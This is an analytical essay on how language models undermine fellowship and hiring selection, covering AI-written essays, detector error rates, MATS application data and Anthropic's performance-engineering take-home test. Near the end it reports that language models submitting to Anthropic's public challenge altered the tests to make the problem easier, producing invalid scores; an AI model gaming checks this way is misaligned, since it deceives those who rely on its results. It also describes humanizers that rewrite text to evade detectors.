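Completing a long application used to be evidence of commitment, because someone who spent three hours on a research proposal probably wanted the place. That evidence is useful to MATS, where commitment to the mission makes up a quarter of the mentors' composite rating. If a model can write the proposal in minutes, finishing it no longer separates committed applicants from casual ones.

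The Ghanaian fellowship used six essays to test motivation, because writing them took effort, but applicants who relied mostly on language models finished faster. When people graded the essays without using AI, 20% of applicants with entirely AI-written applications eventually received an offer, compared with 21% of the others. This suggests that using a model wasn't a sign of a bad candidate, but only about 61 of the applications in this comparison were entirely AI-written, so the true difference could easily be ten percentage points in either direction. An offer also required attending a full day of interviews and exercises in person, and only half of those invited attended, so the interview day may have tested motivation after the essays no longer did.

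Evaluators' reactions can make the loss worse. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* models applicants as putting in effort because evaluators trust a good application. If evaluators start to discount polished writing, effort helps applicants less, so honest applicants also have a reason to try less hard. Responding with longer forms would mainly add work for people who write their own answers.

### When working with the model is part of the skill

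If fellows will do their research with AI agents, a test that bans AI may measure the wrong skills. This is less of a problem if the people who work best without AI also work best with it.

Riedl and Weidmann's data suggest that people who do well alone often do well with AI too, but far from always. People answered 55.5% of the questions correctly alone, and improved by an average of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model. A statistical model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted the answers clearly better than one with a single general ability. The two abilities correlated at .34 in the full sample and at .64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, which allows a better measurement. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but even then at least 38% of the variance in ability with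 AI was unrelated to ability alone.

People whose prompts showed more thought about what information the model had did better with AI, but not clearly better without it. Riedl and Weidmann measured this thought from the prompts, so the result may simply reflect good prompting. A larger concern is that the results may not apply to research, because answering a multiple-choice question with a 2024 model is very different from supervising AI agents for a week.

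The correlation still helps in deciding whether to allow AI in a test. Suppose an unaided task correlates .33 with research that people do alone. If unaided skill is its only link to research done with AI, it correlates .33 × .64, or about .21, with that research. Suppose also that a version allowing AI would correlate .33 with research done with AI if the model could never pass alone. For a single pass/fail task, an AI floor of about .42 would lower that correlation to .21. Banning AI is therefore better only if the floor is above .42 and the program can enforce the ban. With the lower correlation of .34, the break-even floor would be about .79.

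A high score may come from a habit of trusting the model rather than from skill. Riedl and Weidmann analyzed an experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions, and some of these people received fixed advice from an AI. Those who received advice differed in how readily they followed it, by up to nearly as much as they differed in their own judgment. Someone who always trusts the model will score well on tasks it usually gets right and badly on tasks it gets wrong. A test for future researchers therefore needs some tasks on which the model's answer looks good but is wrong, and others on which it is right.

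Researchers disagree about how much of this is good for employers. Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, compare AI to a coach who prepares people for a test, and argue that it can raise validity as well as lower it. Mirowska, in *A Consideration of Immediate and Long-Term Consequences of Generative AI Usage*, replies that employers must first decide what they want to measure, and that unreflective use of AI could undermine their ability to predict later performance. Both positions fit the arithmetic above, since the same help can raise or lower validity depending on the task and the job.

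### The missing validity studies

No published study appears to measure how well the same test predicts later performance with and without AI help. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* comes closest, but its evaluators tried to recognize experience that people already had. Riedl and Weidmann compared performance with and without AI on similar questions, but did not measure anyone's later performance in a job. Peh and colleagues looked for validation studies of the commercial coding tests that now allow an AI assistant and found none.

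Average test scores provide some indirect evidence. *Testing After ChatGPT*, by Dabdoub and Pool, found that average scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test barely changed in large samples of job applicants after ChatGPT's release. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that stable averages can't show which applicants used AI or rule out a change in what the tests measure.

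It does make copying on the scale of the example unlikely for those tests, because 30% of applicants scoring 1.5 standard deviations above average would raise the overall average by 0.45 standard deviations. But a small amount of copying would be hard to detect. If 3% of applicants copied, the average would rise by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which most researchers would call negligible. At MATS's selection ratio, those 3% would take about 16% of the places.

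To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in validity from .33 to .21, a direct comparison would need later performance ratings for more than 900 people tested with AI and as many tested without it. MATS has 631 alumni in total, so a large employer is much better placed to run the study than any fellowship.

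## Application essays and writing samples

Fellowships ask for written answers because writing can show how clearly someone thinks, what they know about the field and how much effort they are willing to make. SPAR, for example, advises applicants to name the papers or topics that guide their interests. It also advises those who describe an experiment to explain their reasons for it, what data they expect and how the result would help AI safety. Doing this well takes time. One applicant, yeedrag, spent eight hours on SPAR's initial application.

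A language model can now write clear prose, find relevant papers, and propose and justify a plausible experiment, which is most of the work in an application essay or writing sample. It has no information about what the applicant has done or why they want the place, although it can invent both. Written answers are therefore still informative when they report checkable facts, but much less so when they only show fluency or general knowledge.

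### Freelance proposals and cover letters

The most detailed evidence on this loss comes from a freelancing website and from cover letters for company jobs. None of it concerns research, so it is more useful for understanding how written applications lose their value than for estimating how much value a fellowship's essays have lost.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and name a price. They had a language model rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and used click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, which predicted whether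 the worker would complete the job. After language models became common, employers valued tailoring far less, and among the workers they hired, tailoring no longer predicted completion. That last result is the closest any of these studies comes to a validity figure.

To estimate the wider damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before language models. In their model, able workers find it easier to write a good proposal, so they put in more effort. Galdin and Silbert inferred each worker's ability from the worker's price and effort, and estimated a correlation of .55 between tailoring and ability. When they removed proposals from the model, leaving employers with only prices and worker profiles, employers hired the top fifth of workers by ability 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often.

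These percentages come from a simulation in which written applications carry no information. They probably overstate the effect on a fellowship, whose reviewers also have test scores, references and interviews. In the simulation, everything employers could see about a worker besides the written application explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to charge more, which made employers less likely to hire them, whereas a fellowship pays everyone the same stipend.

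Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used 5.8 million bids from the same website to study a tool that writes a tailored letter in one click. After the tool launched in April 2023, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool, which were about 17% of the total, and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, but workers who wrote their own letters probably also got less credit for them.

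Employers instead relied more on workers' reputation scores, and the link between those scores and callbacks grew by 22%. A fellowship that reacted the same way would give more weight to well-known universities and past publications, which would disadvantage the newcomers it hopes to discover.

*Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026) reports two field experiments. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a cover letter to one of four large companies. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the experiment. ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, and by 0.32 near the bottom of the range, but the recruiters were not detectably more inclined to offer an interview.

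Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain this by saying that ChatGPT improved the introductions and closings, while recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation. The sample is too small to put much weight on that explanation. The estimated gain for the motivation section was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.38, which includes the gain of 0.25 for introductions. Current models also write much better than ChatGPT 3.5. A fellowship shouldn't assume that applicants can't use a model to write a good answer to its question about motivation.

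### A master's program that banned AI

Applying for a master's degree is much closer to applying for a fellowship. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyzed 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025 to a competitive American public policy program. Applicants write at least five essays, and since 2023 they have had to sign a statement that they did not use generative AI. The commercial detector GPTZero classified at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 22% of applicants in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. AI use was mostly unrelated to test scores, which fits the earlier assumption that people who copy are about as able as those who don't.

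The essays improved after ChatGPT arrived, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and less in substance, such as evidence of leadership or commitment to public service. But in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay an applicant submitted was associated with a chance of admission 7.7 percentage points lower. Adjusting for nearly 400 facts about the applicants reduced this gap to 1.5 points, so about four-fifths of it reflected other differences between applicants. Adjusting for essay quality as well raised the gap to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the typical AI user, who submitted 2.3 such essays.

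Admissions readers seem to have marked down writing that looked like AI, even when it was good. The admissions office had no detector and no system for enforcing its ban, so readers had only their own impressions. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers 100 essays, half of them AI-written, and the officers' AUC for spotting the AI-written ones was .70. The officers also gave lower grades to essays they suspected. About a third of the essays they rated as more likely AI than human were human-written, according to GPTZero. The recruiters in Abbas Nejad and colleagues' second experiment did no better than chance. A reviewer's feeling that a text "sounds like AI" is therefore a poor reason to reject an applicant.

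### Flagged answers at MATS

MATS ran applicants' answers from summer 2026 through another commercial detector, Pangram, which scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one text that scored 0.9 or higher. The share depended heavily on the kind of text.

| Text | Number analyzed | Share flagged |
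|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the applicant's top three choices | 1,977 | 22% |
| Empirical track, two questions | 516 and 1,072 | 38% and 33% |
| Policy and strategy track, two questions | 116 and 291 | 42% and 44% |
| Technical governance track, two questions | 111 and 236 | 51% and 51% |
| Submitted writing samples | 378 and 307 | 7% and 12% |

Many of the samples were presumably work that people had already written for another purpose, while the answers had to be written for the application by a deadline. The two are hard to compare because far fewer people submitted samples, and those people may have differed from the other applicants. The contrast is still a concern for the two governance-related tracks, where writing and arguing well is a large part of the job and applicants relied on models most.

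Streams later ranked 5.1% of the 430 applicants who were flagged on the question about their top three choices, and 9.7% of the 1,546 who scored 0 on it. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large in groups of this size. But the detector score is a weak predictor, with an AUC of .57 when using each applicant's highest score on any text. If MATS had rejected everyone flagged on the top-three question, it would have lost about 22 of the 172 people in these groups whom streams ranked.

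MATS says it cannot tell whether reviewers penalized AI text or the text was worse. The flagged applicants may also have had weaker backgrounds. Their composite scores, which a language model assigned, averaged 1.47, compared with 1.69 for the others, so human reviewers' dislike of AI prose can't explain that difference. At the master's program, most of the raw gap disappeared after adjusting for applicants' other characteristics. MATS made no such adjustment, and much of its gap might disappear with one. MATS concludes that "the current implicit penalty seems to work", but its data don't establish that there was a penalty.

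An experiment could separate these explanations. MATS could take answers with a score of 0, have a language model rewrite them without changing their content, and show each reviewer one version at random. If reviewers preferred the originals, they would be penalizing the style. The experiment would not show whether flagged applicants go on to do worse research, and one cohort would contain too few flagged fellows to find out.

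### How often detectors are wrong

Some AI detectors deserve their bad reputation. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that seven widely used detectors classified more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The share of manuscripts classified as AI-generated ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector.

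The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag human writing far less often. On the master's essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of each year's applicants and GPTZero 0.5% to 1.4%. Isley and colleagues found no higher rate for international applicants. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 older web pages.

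A detector's error rate can depend on its settings and the length of the text. Pangram has a "mixed" label for texts that are partly AI-written. When Isley and colleagues counted that label as a violation, the share of wrongly flagged applicants rose to between 6% and 12%. Some detectors are less reliable on short answers than on essays. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. The Decoder reported on an earlier comparison in which Pangram's error rates generally stayed below 1% even on short texts, but two competitors performed poorly on very short ones.

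Detectors miss more AI-written text when someone tries to fool them. Epoch AI found that they caught nearly everything a model wrote from a simple prompt. When the model imitated five samples of an author's writing, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages, and about a quarter of those in scientific writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) passed AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detection. Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4% of them.

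### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged applicant has been falsely accused depends on how many others submitted a model's text. Suppose 2,200 people apply and a detector catches 90% of those who submit a model's text. The table shows the result for two rates of copying and two rates of false accusation. The lower false accusation rate is typical of Pangram's stricter label, and the higher rate is typical of the looser setting that includes "mixed".

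| Applicants who copy | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Copiers caught | Honest people flagged | Honest share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5% | 594 | 8 | 1% |
| 30% | 8% | 594 | 123 | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 59 | 11 | 15% |
| 3% | 8% | 59 | 171 | 74% |

A flag is strong evidence when copying is widespread and the detector is on its strict setting, but three-quarters of accusations are false when copying is rare and the setting is loose. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) recommends that an institution first decide what rate of false accusations it can tolerate and then choose a detector that stays below it. Of the detectors tested in the paper, only Pangram met a 0.5% limit without losing accuracy.

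Detecting copied essays can restore much of the gain from selection that copying removes. In the earlier example with 30% copying, that gain fell from 0.67 to 0.30 standard deviations. If the program removed 90% of the copiers, the 66 who remained would still take about 28 of the 120 places, but the gain would rise to about 0.50. If a third of the copiers used a humanizer and the detector caught only 4% of those, the gain would be about 0.38. A detector is therefore worth having against careless copying, but it also leaves the program with a higher proportion of people who worked to avoid it.

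A false accusation mostly harms the accused. In the first row of the table, the program wrongly flags eight honest people, and on average fewer than one of them would have won a place. But if the program disqualifies them, it accuses all eight of cheating, in a small field where they hope to work. A program can avoid most of this harm by treating a flag as a reason to seek other evidence, such as a short conversation about the answer, and by following up only on applicants who would otherwise advance.

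Human writing edited by a model is a harder problem than false alarms on purely human text. Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the original 2013–15 abstracts. The instructions to the model asked for at least some rewriting, so the rates for correcting grammar alone could be lower.

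Suppose 300 of the 1,540 honest applicants in the first row had written their own answers and then asked a model to polish them. The detector would flag 64% of them, or 192 people, who would make up about a quarter of all flags. If the rules permit editing, all 192 would be falsely accused. MATS's 37% is uncertain for the same reason. If Pangram's error rate was similar to its rate on the master's essays, only about 11 of the 772 flagged applicants had used no AI, but nobody knows how many of the rest had written a draft themselves.

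### Choosing a rule

For applications due in September 2026, MATS banned applicants from using language models to write any part of the application unless a particular work test or form explicitly permits it. MATS monitors for their use and may disqualify people who break the rule. This is firmer than a signed promise, which more than half of the master's applicants apparently broke. However, the rule is unclear about editing. Someone who has a model correct the English in their own answer may believe they have complied, and Pangram may well flag them. Non-native speakers have the most to gain from such help. At the master's program, GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 69% of international applicants in 2025 and 39% of domestic ones. A program that bans models should say whether the ban covers grammar, translation and feedback on a draft. Isley and colleagues say that few universities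 give applicants any formal guidance.

Asking applicants to disclose their AI use gives them a reason to hide it. In Abbas Nejad and colleagues' second experiment, 401 recruiters graded letters from the first experiment. Recruiters who knew which letters had AI help gave better grades to strong letters written without it, and were more likely to invite those applicants. Disclosure also does little to restore lost information. The evaluators in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* knew which writers had been able to use ChatGPT and still made more mistakes about those writers' expertise. A program could use anonymous disclosure to learn how common AI use is, but it shouldn't expect honest answers from applicants who think a reviewer will see their answers.

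Letting applicants use language models freely needs no enforcement, and it stops rewarding people for breaking the rules. It also removes much of the reason for grading the prose. Applicants may still differ in how much care they take. On Freelancer.com, most workers sent the AI tool's cover letters with little or no editing. Cui and colleagues found that, among letters written with the tool, one standard deviation more editing time went with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the chance of an offer. That increase is about two-thirds of the average chance. Workers may have edited more when the job suited them, so this doesn't show that editing helped. A fellowship that allows free use should still collect written answers, since it has to know which research an applicant wants to do, but it should give the quality of the writing very little weight.

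A program can ask for earlier work instead of an essay, which a model can write in minutes. Work published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost certainly the applicant's own, or at least a human's, but it is now four years old, and many promising applicants were still at school then. Newer work is more relevant, but a model is more likely to have written it. A draft history, or a co-author who can describe the applicant's part, is better evidence of authorship than a date. Detectors flagged few of MATS's writing samples, which is encouraging, but they were also weakest on scientific writing, so they may have missed some AI text. The main drawback is for people whose jobs or courses gave them nothing they can share. A program could let them submit something else, such as documented code.

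Of these options, only live writing, on a supervised computer or in a monitored call, directly shows what someone can write unaided. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin also recommends live conversations, and perhaps live tests, for more valuable jobs. Live writing takes a lot of staff time if it is used early. If two readers each spent ten minutes on every answer, they would need more than 730 hours in total for all 2,200 applicants, compared with about 67 hours for 200 applicants near the final cut-off, not counting supervision. Live writing also favors quick writers and native speakers, so reviewers should grade the argument and ignore the polish. A good prompt would ask applicants to criticize a short research result they haven't seen before, because that is closer to a fellow's work than explaining why they want to join.

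## Timed work samples and coding tests

A computer can score code by running it, so hundreds of applicants can take a test without anyone having to read their answers. Automatic scoring also helps a language model, which can keep changing its code until the score stops improving. The best-documented example is Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers, who make its software run faster on AI chips. More than 1,000 candidates have taken the test since early 2024, and Anthropic has redesigned it twice because of its own models.

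### A test that resembled the job

Tristan Hume, a lead on the performance team, spent two weeks designing the test. As Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), candidates received a simulator of an imaginary AI chip and a slow program that ran on it. They rewrote the program to finish in as few clock cycles as possible. The chip had several cores, could run several instructions per cycle, and could apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The starting program used none of these features, and candidates added them step by step. The first version of the test also contained a bug that candidates had to fix first.

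Hume wanted the task to be enjoyable and to resemble real work without requiring specialist knowledge. Candidates had four hours, worked unobserved in their own editor, and could use AI as they would on the job. There were many separate improvements to find, so luck mattered less and one missed idea wouldn't ruin a score. Even strong candidates couldn't finish, which left room for the best scores to differ.

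The test's early results were promising. One candidate scored far above everyone else, and soon after joining he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Anthropic also hired several people straight from undergraduate degrees because of their scores, and they became some of the team's best engineers. They are better evidence for the test than the top scorer, since their résumés alone might not have got them hired. If the test had a validity of .33, someone who scored 2.5 standard deviations above average would have about an 81% chance of outperforming the average candidate, but that chance would be 50% even if scores didn't predict performance at all. Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance, and doesn't mention anyone who scored well and then disappointed.

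### How Claude caught up

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every result people had achieved in four hours.

He found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test from there. He also cut the time limit from four hours to two because candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which delayed hiring by weeks. The shorter limit probably helped the models, because people typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem.

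The second version lasted several months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped, as most people did, at what looked like a hard limit on memory speed. When Hume gave the model the achievable cycle count, it found a way past the limit, and after two hours it had matched the best human result. The person who achieved that result had relied heavily on Claude 4.

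Suppose that in the earlier copying example, with 2,200 applicants for 120 places and a test with a validity of .33, everyone may now use the model and submits the better of their own answer and the model's. The cut-off is 1.6 standard deviations above the average unaided score. If the model scores below that, the same 120 people get in as without the model. If it scores 2.0 standard deviations above the average, only about 50 people beat it. Everyone else ties at the model's score, and the program has to fill the other 70 places by lottery among them.

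| Model's score (standard deviations above the average unaided score) | People who beat it | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 147 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 14 | 0.10 |
| 3.0 | 3 | 0.03 |

This is roughly what happened at Anthropic. Because it wanted only the very best candidates, a model that beat half of them did little harm to its test, but a model that matched the best candidate left almost nothing to select on. A program can therefore see no problem for a year and then lose most of a test's value after one or two model releases. An early filter that keeps 600 people fails sooner, because its cut-off is only 0.6 standard deviations above average. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because some people can improve on the model's answer, and their scores would partly reflect that skill.

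### Giving up realism

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He didn't want to, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because his engineers still do important work alongside Claude, such as difficult debugging, system design and checking that systems are correct. Others suggested requiring candidates to beat Claude's score by a wide margin. Hume worried that Claude works so fast that a candidate trying to steer it would always be behind, and that the best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

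Hume first tried a new problem based on one of the harder optimizations he had done at work, which involved rearranging data on a chip without causing memory conflicts. Opus 4.5 found a way to avoid the rearrangement altogether. He changed the problem to rule that out, and the model solved it anyway once he gave it more time to think. He now believes the problem was too familiar. Engineers on many kinds of chip have struggled with it, so Claude had plenty of training data.

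Hume settled on puzzles inspired by Zachtronics programming games. Candidates write programs in a tiny, heavily restricted instruction set, using as few instructions as possible. Hume provides no debugging tools, so candidates also have to judge whether building some is worth the time. Opus 4.5 failed a medium-hard puzzle, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still outperform it. Early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work. This is encouraging, but a résumé already shows past work, so the test is worth having only if it adds to that information.

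Hume regrets the loss of the original and writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." The puzzles are probably closer to a test of general reasoning than to a work sample, and the most recent validity estimates are .23 for cognitive ability tests and .33 for work samples. The switch could still be right, because for a single pass/fail task that half of the applicants can do unaided, an AI floor above about .35 would lower a realistic task's validity below .23.

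### Whether the puzzles still work

Anthropic has released several stronger models since January 2026 but does not appear to have published any of their results on the puzzles. At the end of October, TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) still described the puzzles as the current version of the test. Evidence from similar tasks mostly suggests that the newer models would do well on them.

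Hume published the original test as an open challenge with no time limit, and said at the time that the best human solution was well ahead of Claude's. In February, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (sambhavg, 2026) reported a solution of 1,218 cycles (lower is better), which beat anything Opus 4.5 had achieved. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the guide to a public leaderboard, lists later models.

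| Solver | Conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in Anthropic's own test setup | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved setup | 1,363 |
| sambhavg | No time limit | 1,218 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

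Fable 5 needed 18% fewer cycles than sambhavg. Paradigm warns that these results come from single runs, and people had been discussing solutions in public for months, so the model may have learned some of the tricks in training. Nobody outside Anthropic should have seen the puzzles' solutions.

Tests in unfamiliar programming languages stayed hard for models longer than tests in ordinary ones. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 problems in deliberately strange languages such as Brainfuck, and the models solved between 0% and 11%. The best models solved all of the same problems in Python or JavaScript. This gap supports Hume's choice of a strange instruction set, but the results date from March 2026 and progress on puzzles has been quick. According to Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, those two models solved a puzzle game in which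 Claude Sonnet 4 had finished only the introductory level a year earlier.

The best models can therefore probably now solve the puzzles that Opus 4.5 failed to solve in January, at least in their original form. Anyone who wants to use similar puzzles could first test new models on *ISA-Bench* (2026), which has 92 tasks from five programming games with custom instruction sets. It scores solutions automatically, but models may have seen some of the games' solutions before.

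Another Anthropic manager has stopped using coding interviews. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) says they were "a weak but useful predictor" until recently, but he now learns nothing from them because Claude is better at the exercises. He adds that his team's most effective people succeed however good they are at these tests. Most of them presumably had to pass a coding interview to join, so that observation has the same weakness as MATS's near-zero correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings. His better argument is that the job no longer depends much on the skill these interviews test. The change applies only to his own team, and TechSpot reports that he has no settled replacement. For now he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste.

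### MATS's research-taste test

In summer 2026, MATS tried to test research judgment directly by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. Applicants received a score and one of four grades. Each empirical stream chose whether to use the test, and 393 of the 791 empirical applicants in the third stage took it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test predicted whether a stream ranked an applicant with an AUC of .63. The composite score predicted this about equally well for the same applicants, with an AUC of .62.

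| Result | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Marked as having misused AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The 24 people whom MATS marked as having misused AI scored almost the same on average as the people in the top grade. That is roughly one and a half standard deviations above everyone else's average, the same advantage assumed for copiers in the earlier example. The score alone can't distinguish an excellent applicant from a language model. MATS doesn't explain how it identified the 24 or estimate how many it missed. If it caught only half of the misuse, and those it missed scored as well as those it caught, up to 24 of the 55 people in the top grade could be undetected copiers.

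MATS checked the test only against mentors' choices at admission, and the mentors may have seen the scores. MATS says that streams "looked past the score when there was evidence of AI misuse", which suggests they had both the score and the evidence. Streams still ranked three of the 24. If mentors saw the scores before ranking anyone, some of the difference between 47% and 12% comes from mentors following the test. The streams that asked for the test presumably planned to use it.

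The test's scores were almost uncorrelated with the composite score (.03), so the two together should predict rankings better than either alone. If both follow bell curves, the combined AUC would be about .68. MATS says the test adds no dramatic value. This understates its value, but that hardly matters until ratings of the summer 2026 fellows are available to compare with the scores.

MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* suggests keeping only one of the test's two parts because their scores correlate at .64. By the usual formula for test length, a single part would have about 90% of the validity of both. Dropping one part is reasonable if it halves the time for hundreds of applicants, and the program could use the saved time for a different kind of task.

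The same analysis covers a writing test that 82 policy and governance applicants took. MATS comments that ranked applicants scored "visibly higher", but in its own table ranked and unranked applicants have the same mean (3.2) and the same median (3.5). Streams ranked only 16 of the 82, so a true gap of half a standard deviation, about the size of the gap on the research-taste test, could fail to show up by chance. The data therefore don't show whether the writing test is useful.

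### Four ways to run a timed test

A program has to decide whether applicants may use AI, and then how to get an informative score under that rule. The table compares the main options.

| Design | What the score reflects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, supervised | What the applicant can do alone | It misses skill at working with AI, and supervision is expensive |
| No AI, on trust | The applicant's skill or the model's, depending on who obeys | It rewards people who break the rule |
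| AI allowed, with a task the model can't finish | What the applicant adds to the model | A new model finishes the task |
| AI allowed, followed by questions about the work | Understanding and judgment | It depends on the questioner and takes staff time |

Supervision is becoming common in industry. In a ZipRecruiter survey reported by TechSpot, around 70% of information-sector employers had moved their skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out. Supervising by video call is less secure than testing in person. In The Pragmatic Engineer's survey of 63 interviewers, 81% of those at large technology companies had suspected candidates of using AI to cheat in remote interviews. Even a perfectly supervised test would differ from the job, because fellows rarely work without AI. The software company Elicit says in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* that its engineers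 spend most of the day steering AI agents. For some jobs, it still gives short unaided tasks early on to check that people are fluent in a programming language. It is sensible to limit unaided tests to short, early checks of this kind.

Banning model use and trusting applicants to comply is the cheapest option and now the hardest to defend. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells candidates to complete take-home tests without Claude unless told otherwise. This approach worked tolerably when models gave mediocre answers. On MATS's research-taste test, however, applicants could apparently match the top grade just by breaking the rule, which put honest applicants of average ability at a large disadvantage.

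Hume's tests allowed AI and used a task that AI couldn't finish. An open contest goes further by removing the time limit. OpenAI ran one called Parameter Golf, in which people could use AI agents. *What Parameter Golf taught us* says the contest helped OpenAI find people with exceptional "taste and persistence". But the agents made it harder to review and score entries and to decide who deserved credit. A contest like this suits a company that wants a few outstanding people and doesn't mind missing others. It favors applicants with free time, a drawback for a fellowship that also wants people who are working or studying.

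Questions after a task can be informative even when a model can solve it. At Elicit, candidates use their own machine and any AI tools they like on a task with more requirements than they can meet in the time allowed. Interviewers look at what candidates do first, what they check, and whether they can explain their decisions. One strong candidate spent the first ten minutes reading the specification and planning with an agent, noticed a gap in the specification that most others missed, and never finished all the requirements. Weak candidates accepted large changes from the model without reading them. Elicit adopted this design after Opus 4.5 solved its new take-home test almost on the first attempt. Elicit had used these interviews for only a few months when it described them, and it reported impressions rather than results.

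Other employers are moving the same way with equally little evidence. Seldo (2026), in *A proposal*, notes that Canva and Meta have each replaced an interview round with an AI-assisted one and that Google is testing the idea, but "nobody is trumpeting a solution yet". Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Four Years of GenAI*, surveyed 24 hiring professionals, half of whom allowed AI in technical interviews. Some said that explaining one's work is hard to fake, but only 27% were very or extremely confident that their interviews could separate real skill from AI-assisted work. The sample is tiny and came largely from the researchers' own networks, so the survey shows little more than that practice is unsettled.

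Asking applicants about work they did with AI is probably the best design for fellowships, because it comes closest to what fellows do and remains useful when the model can complete the task. The technical interviewer's time limits how early a program can use it. Half-hour interviews would take 100 hours for 200 applicants and 1,100 hours for all 2,200. An early test needs automatic scoring, so it should be either supervised or hard enough that the model's answer alone fails.

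### Checking a task before applicants see it

One teacher in Mahmoud and colleagues' survey runs each assignment through an AI tool and uses the assignment only if the tool fails. This is the right idea, but the check is too weak. AI failed to solve Hume's transposition problem in ordinary attempts but solved it in a longer one, and Opus 4.5 got past the memory limit only after Hume gave it a target. A better procedure has five steps.

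1. **Have people try it.** Ask several past fellows to do the task with AI in the time allowed. They should be unfamiliar with it, because whoever wrote the task will find it too easy.

2. **Run the strongest current models, using several strategies.** Paste in the whole task, then try it in pieces. Tell the model what score is possible, give it more time than applicants will have, and let it revise its answer after seeing its score. The strategy makes a large difference: Opus 4.5 went from 1,790 cycles in a casual session to 1,363 in Anthropic's best setup. Twenty runs of each of five strategies make 100 runs, which is a modest effort compared with the 1,200 hours that 600 applicants would spend on a two-hour task.

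3. **Check that the scores are real.** After Anthropic released its test, none of the first day's solutions below 1,300 cycles were valid, because language models had altered the tests to make the problem easier, according to Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the challenge. The program should score every answer on a clean copy that applicants can't change. Paradigm also repeats each run on nine fresh sets of random data and counts the worst result.

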